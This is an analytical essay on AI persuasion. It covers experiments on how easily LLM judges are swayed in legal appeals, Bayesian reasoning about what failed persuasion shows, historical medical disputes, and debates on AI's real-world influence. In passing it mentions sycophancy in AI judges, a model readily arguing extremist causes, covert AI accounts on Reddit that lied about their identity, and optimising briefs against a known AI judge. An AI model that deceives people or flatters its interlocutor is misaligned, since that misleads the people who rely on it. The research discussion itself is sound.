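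A hidden instruction is plain manipulation, and a conference can search for it. A model that ordinary arguments sway too easily is a harder problem. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, using 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges in each appeal had disagreed, so a competent lawyer could reasonably favour either side. Four AI models of differing skill wrote 1,200 arguments, and 20 versions of AI models acted as judge. Each AI judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different models, then picked a winner.

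Because each advocate appeared at random on either side of each case, a judge that ignored the quality of the advocacy would have let each advocate win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that half:

persuadability = |wins of advocate A − wins of advocate B| / (2 × number of trials)

A score of 0 means the advocate's identity made no difference, and a score of 0.5 means the same advocate always won. All 20 judges scored above 0. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63% to over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

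Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests on the same judges. In one, they swapped the order of the two sides, and in the other, they gave each judge an argument for only the side it had originally rejected. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Swapping the order changed the result | One-sided argument changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two tests) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
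| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano, a small model, was probably the worst judge of the five, although it looks the hardest to sway in the first column. Swapping the order changed its answer more than half the time, so it seems to have chosen partly at random and been unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one. Gemini's low scores more likely reflect a view of its own. Its answer changed in 11% of swaps, but the order may not have caused all of those changes. Given no arguments, Gemini gave its most common answer 92% of the time, and a judge that consistent can still give different answers in up to 15% of pairs of identical trials.

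The wording of the request can also matter more than the argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11% of the time when it read a one-sided argument, but 55% of the time when the same argument was a reply to its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with whoever is talking to them. Such a model is safer to use in court than in a private conversation with one party, because a case with two opposing sides has no single person to agree with.

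Some of what swayed these models may have been better legal points, which should influence a judge. To check, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had used. If the weaker advocates had been losing mainly because they missed the best points, the summary should have closed much of the gap. It helped only slightly, which suggests that much of the stronger advocates' advantage came from how they presented the case. Human judges did not decide the same cases on the same arguments, so the experiment cannot show whether AI judges are easier to sway than people. The models also date from late 2025, and the larger ones mostly kept to their decisions better than the smaller ones when given only one side's arguments.

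An AI judge would be easier to prepare for than a human one, even if it were no easier to persuade. A lawyer who knows which model a court or agency uses, and can get access to it, can test a thousand versions of a brief on it overnight and file the one that wins most often, which she cannot do with a human judge.

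## What does a failed attempt to persuade show about ability?

Failed advocacy is a sustained but unsuccessful attempt to win over an expert community or institution. If scientists spend twenty years failing to win over a ministry, the failure alone does not show that they argued badly or that no argument could have worked. It counts against their ability only to the extent that an able advocate would probably have succeeded in the same situation.

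### What one failure is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on this:

odds of ability after a failure = odds before × P(failure if able) / P(failure if unable)

Suppose an observer thinks an advocate is equally likely to be able or unable, then watches him fail to persuade a ministry to change a rule. Suppose also that able advocates fail with this ministry 90% of the time and unable ones 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, so the observer's confidence that the advocate is able should fall only from 50% to about 48%.

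Now suppose the ministry guarantees every advocate an hour with an official who can change the rule on her own. Able advocates then fail 30% of the time and unable ones 90%. Because able advocates are one-third as likely to fail, one failure lowers the estimated probability that an advocate is able from 50% to 25%.

| Setting | Able advocates fail | Unable advocates fail | Estimate after a failure | Estimate after a success |
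|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach | 90% | 99% | 48% | 91% |
| Guaranteed hearing | 30% | 90% | 25% | 88% |

When nearly everyone fails, a success is much more informative about ability than a failure. But the observer has to know how many people tried. Out of 1,000 advocates who lack ability and make an ordinary approach, about ten will succeed anyway, and they may well write books about their methods.

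These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to find. The observer would need to know how other advocates of known ability did when making a similar request to the same institution.

### Why ten failures may count as one

An advocate who fails ten times looks much worse than one who fails once. If the ten failures in the ordinary setting were independent, the observer would multiply the odds by 0.91 for each failure, and the estimate would fall from 50% to 28%.

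Failures at one institution are seldom independent, though. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the finance ministry has quietly ruled the change out, in which case everyone fails every time. If it hasn't, able advocates fail half the time and unable ones 95% of the time. The chance of a single failure is the same as before, 90% for the able (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 99% for the unable (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95). The chance of ten failures in a row is very different:

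able: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

unable: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

The estimate is now 47%, hardly lower than after one failure. It falls to its lowest point, about 46%, after four failures, and further failures then help the advocate's reputation. After fifty, the estimate is back above 49%, because by then the observer is 99% sure that the finance ministry is to blame.

The same reasoning applies to campaign texts from AI agents, about 99% of which led to no conversation. Nearly all of them failed because people don't answer texts from strangers, so a million ignored texts shouldn't count as a million tests of an AI system's arguments. To learn more about ability, an observer needs failures with different possible causes, such as a failed attempt at a second institution with a different finance minister.

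### Which causes would also stop an AI system?

Failures have four main causes, and they differ in how well they carry over from human advocates to AI systems.

| Cause of failure | Example | Would it also stop an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| The persuader | He publishes late, insults critics or forgets a key study | Often not |
| The listener | She never reads the message, or distrusts its source | Often |
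| The institution | A veto, an empty budget, a threat to someone's promotion | Yes |
| A weak case | The evidence doesn't support the claim | Yes, if the system is honest |

The limits of human skill are a poor guide to what AI can do. Champion debaters lost to AI systems largely because they could not type as many facts in 15 minutes. If a human campaign failed because nobody had time to answer 400 detailed objections from officials, an AI system might succeed with the same case.

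If an attempt failed because of vetoes or incentives, a more able persuader would face the same ones. A minister who will lose her seat if a hospital closes has the same reason to keep it open whoever argues for closing it. An able persuader might find a version of the plan that every veto holder can accept, but if no such version exists, extra skill won't help.

A listener's resistance is harder to classify because better persuasion can overcome only some of it. An AI system could patiently clear up a misunderstanding that a human advocate had missed, but it couldn't make the listener open an email. It may also lack some human advantages. Phone calls from voters influenced legislators in Michigan, probably because the callers could vote, which an AI system can't do.

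When a weak case fails to persuade, the failure reflects well on the listener. An AI system might succeed by finding better evidence, but that would be an improvement in research rather than in persuasion. It might also succeed by deceiving people, so people should worry about a persuader that always succeeds.

The causes can reinforce each other, since an abusive advocate gives listeners a reason to stop listening. The clearest way to separate them is to see what happens when one changes and the others stay the same, and two famous disputes in medicine nearly allow that comparison.

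### Semmelweis

In 1846, 11.4% of the women who gave birth in the first maternity clinic at Vienna's General Hospital died, mostly from childbed fever, compared with 2.8% in the second clinic. Midwives ran the second clinic, while doctors and medical students ran the first and often came to it straight from dissecting corpses. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor at the first clinic, concluded that the doctors and students were carrying deadly matter on their hands. He made them wash their hands in a solution of chlorinated lime. In 1848, the first clinic's death rate was 1.3%, about the same as the second's.

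Most leading obstetricians in Europe rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's explanation of childbed fever despite his evidence. His hospital did not renew his post in 1849, and he died in an asylum in 1865, before the profession accepted his explanation.

All four causes seem to have contributed to Semmelweis's failure. He was a poor advocate who let friends publish the first accounts, did not publish his own book until 1861, and then wrote open letters accusing his opponents of murder. To accept his view, his listeners had to accept that they had killed their own patients. The head of the clinic, Johann Klein, opposed him and had power over his job. And although his figures were strong, his theory had gaps. Nobody could explain how an invisible trace of matter could kill, and childbed fever also broke out in places where nobody dissected corpses.

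Ignaz Semmelweis's lack of tact may not be the most important reason he failed to persuade other doctors, though it is the best remembered. Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American doctor and one of the most admired writers of his time, argued in 1843 that doctors and nurses carried childbed fever from patient to patient. Two leading professors of obstetrics in Philadelphia were still dismissing the idea in the 1850s. The comparison isn't exact, because Holmes had a collection of cases but no experiment like the one in Vienna. Still, he met similar resistance, which suggests that better prose alone would not have won the argument. Opinion shifted after the work of Louis Pasteur and Joseph Lister gave doctors a reason to believe that something too small to see could cause disease.

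An AI system in Semmelweis's place could have written up the figures in 1848, sent them to every obstetrician in Europe in their own languages, and answered each critic politely. That might have saved many lives in hospitals whose directors were undecided. But it could not have supplied the missing biology by argument, or removed Klein. Deaths in Vienna fell because Semmelweis gave an order to junior staff, and he had to persuade only the people he had no authority over.

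### Bacteria and ulcers

In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors in Perth, Australia, reported in *The Lancet* that nearly all the ulcer patients they had examined carried a curved bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Most specialists blamed ulcers on acid, and many did not believe bacteria were the cause. Acid-reducing drugs were among the world's best-selling medicines.

The early evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight, though popular accounts often treat these specialists as closed-minded. The bacteria might have caused the ulcers, or they might have settled in stomachs that were already damaged. Both explanations predict that most ulcer patients will carry the bacteria, so finding them in patients has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Many people without ulcers carried them too. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria to prove his point, and developed an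 inflamed stomach but no ulcer.

Treatment trials could distinguish between the two explanations. Enno Hentschel and colleagues (1993) gave 104 patients in Vienna an acid-reducing drug with either antibiotics or a placebo. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 8% of the patients who took antibiotics and 86% of those who took the placebo. In February 1994, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry the bacterium. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

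Marshall was presumably not much more persuasive in 1994 than in 1984. The evidence had improved, and the profession changed its mind within about a year of the clearest trial. The scepticism of 1985 reflected the state of the evidence rather than Marshall's ability. An AI system might have pushed for the decisive trial sooner, but it would still have had to wait a year to see which patients' ulcers came back.

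A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in the late 1950s. He ran no controlled trial and could not get his results published, and a disciplinary committee fined him. He was largely right about the treatment, but his colleagues had no good way of knowing that.

Semmelweis and Marshall are famous partly because they were right. Many more people have failed to convince doctors of something false, and almost nobody remembers them. Anyone who judges from the famous cases will therefore overestimate how often a profession is wrong when it resists an argument.

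### A weak claim that won

Experts have also accepted claims they had the training to reject. In 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. Among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic, they had found only four well-documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it. The letter contained no evidence about people who take narcotics at home for months.

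Pamela Leung and colleagues (2017) found 608 citations of the letter. In 72% of them, the writers used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and in 81% they didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. From 1996, the drug company Purdue Pharma promoted its opioid painkiller OxyContin to doctors, telling them that the risk of addiction was below 1%. Annual sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000.

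Any doctor who looked up the letter could have seen that the short hospital stays it described differed from long-term treatment. But checking seemed unnecessary because the letter had appeared in a respected journal and was then cited hundreds of times. Purdue's success in persuading doctors is therefore no evidence that its case was good.

Purdue's success with doctors is only partial evidence that it argued skilfully. The company also roughly doubled its sales force and paid for thousands of doctors, nurses and pharmacists to attend conferences, and many doctors sincerely wanted to do more for patients in pain. Money, access and willing listeners can make a persuader look more able than they are, and a capable persuader can look incompetent if someone vetoes the decision.

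### Do missing effects mean the studies are wrong?

The current dispute about AI persuasion depends on whether a failure to persuade is evidence of inability. Tadepalli points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use today's AI systems. If these systems were superhuman persuaders, he argues, somebody would be getting visible results. He finds none in the American midterms, in foreign influence operations or on social media, and concludes that success in a study does not carry over to the real world.

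He blames the conditions of the studies, which he calls "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have agreed to pay attention, and they treat the AI system as a trustworthy source by default. They probably don't hold their views very strongly, or they wouldn't have agreed to take part. He limits his claim to direct communication, so it would not cover an AI system that controlled what a social media platform recommends.

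Linch, who writes for the research group Forethought, uses similar reasoning to rate current AI systems' persuasive ability as only between that of the median person and the median professional. He accepts that AI beats experts in experiments, but he calls the set-ups contrived and gives more weight to his overall impression that AI persuasion has had little effect in the world.

How strongly the missing effects support either hypothesis depends on what ability means. Suppose it means how far a persuader can move someone who is already listening. Campaigns that used AI agents got a conversation from roughly 1.2% of their texts. In the contests with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved attitudes by about 13 points. On the generous assumption that each text conversation moved votes by as much, the average effect on everyone who got a text would be about 0.16 points. Polls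 before the midterms missed by about four points, so an effect this small would have gone undetected whether AI was brilliant or mediocre in conversation. The failure to see one therefore has a likelihood ratio very close to 1 and is almost no evidence for either hypothesis.

Linch's broader definition also covers skills such as capturing attention and founding ideologies. A system with those abilities should have been able to get more than 1% of people to reply. Suppose such a system had a 50% chance of producing a visible effect by now, and a system without those abilities had a 5% chance of appearing to produce one, through luck or misreading. Seeing no effect then lowers an initial 50% estimate that the system has these abilities to about 34% (0.50 / (0.50 + 0.95)), which is evidence against great ability in the broad sense but not conclusive.

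Tadepalli is right that the studies are a bad guide to what AI systems will achieve when nobody has to listen to them. But the missing effects give little reason to doubt that AI systems can out-argue people who do have to listen. Simon takes roughly this position.

### Little use, unseen successes and weak prompts

People who think AI is more able than its record suggests have three main replies.

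Hardly anyone has seriously tried to use AI to persuade institutions. Most spending on AI-made political advertising went to pictures and video, and nobody has published a careful attempt to win over a ministry with an AI system. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme causes such as terrorism, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request in the test, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. Refusals therefore can't explain much of the lack of attempts, since a propagandist could have switched models. Slow adoption is a better explanation, because the models that beat the debaters had existed for only about a year by the midterms, and institutions often take longer than that to make even small changes.

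Another reply is that successful AI persuasion is hard to spot because it looks like good human work. Anna Bond, an employment lawyer quoted by Zvi in *AI #156 Part 2*, used to receive workplace grievances that were about as long as an email. Some now run to about 30 pages, and she suspects that AI is behind them. Zvi thinks the bigger problem will come when AI knows the "magic words" that oblige an institution to act. An AI system that uses them can change what an organisation does without persuading anyone there. Patrick McKenzie, a finance writer whom Zvi quotes, thinks the right to due process in the American constitution creates many such words.

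This is good evidence of unseen use but not of unseen success, because nobody has shown that the longer grievances win more often. The reply is also stronger for some decisions than for others, since a thousand small rulings by different employers could all shift slightly without anyone noticing, while a large swing in a national election would show up in the results.

The third reply is that users don't get the best out of the models. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of the study of 19 models, identifies extra training and instructions as the strongest ways to make a model more persuasive. A typical campaign uses little of either. Linch adds that the undisclosed accounts on Reddit did much better than the same model had in OpenAI's tests. The accounts lied about who they were, and he thinks this makes the experiment more realistic, since anyone using AI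 to seize power would lie too.

But weak prompts can account for only part of the gap. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports that models told to supply facts were 27% more persuasive than models given basic instructions, so a campaign using basic instructions would still get about 79% of the better result. The format may matter more, because text messages are short. Each extra factual statement was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, according to The Decoder, so a text exchange with 20 fewer claims might lose about 6 points. That is a large loss, but the campaigns had already lost about 99% of their audience before any conversation began.

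### When excuses explain too much

Each of these replies is reasonable on its own, but someone who uses one of them for every failure makes the claim of great ability impossible to test. They can say that voters weren't listening, that officials weren't free to act, and, when scientists listened and were free to agree but still weren't persuaded, that the developers used the wrong prompt.

A failed attempt to persuade is little evidence against a persuader's ability only if able persuaders would usually have failed too. Someone who dismisses a failure to sway a government because 95% of able persuaders would have failed is also saying that an able persuader has only a 5% chance of succeeding. They can't then warn that AI will soon control governments by argument alone, unless they can name something that is about to change, such as officials starting to consult the system every day.

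Human advocates make the same mistake when they blame every defeat on politics or closed minds, and so do their critics when they treat a defeat as proof of a bad argument. By the critics' standard, both sides in the long debates about AI risk argued badly, because neither persuaded the other.

A failed attempt is easier to interpret when advocates state their excuses beforehand. An advocate who thinks the finance ministry will block her proposal can say so, and also say how far she expects health ministry officials to change their position. If they don't change it at all, she can't blame the finance ministry's veto for that.

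### Failures that would count

A failed attempt to persuade is strong evidence against the persuader's ability when the listener heard the argument and had the power to act on it alone, the case was good, and other persuaders succeeded in the same conditions. The last condition matters most because it shows that success was possible.

A few failures by AI systems come close to showing a lack of ability. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance when it had to ask questions to find out what a simulated listener wanted, while ordinary people did moderately well. This is evidence of a weakness, at least in that model. AI tied with coached debaters at a human writing pace, which is similar evidence against superhuman skill. The eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot is weaker evidence because the chatbot had few chances to argue.

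The experiments with human lobbyists in two state legislatures are a fairly good test of how much information influences legislators, since a legislator can post a tweet or cosponsor a bill without anyone's permission. But the experimenters fixed whom the lobbyists approached and how, so the results are weak evidence about lobbyists' ability in general.

A better test for AI would use many officials who each have a separate small decision to make, such as whether to include a proven reminder in a letter they already send. Skilled human advocates would present the same case to a similar group, and every official would agree in advance to spend an hour on it. Suppose able persuaders win over 30% of such officials and unable ones 10%. An able persuader would then have about a 0.08% chance of failing with all of the first 20 (0.7²⁰), and an unable one about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). If an AI system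 failed with all 20, an observer who had initially put the chance that it was able at 50% should lower that to below 1%, provided that the officials didn't all refuse for the same reason, such as a department memo telling them to ignore the system.
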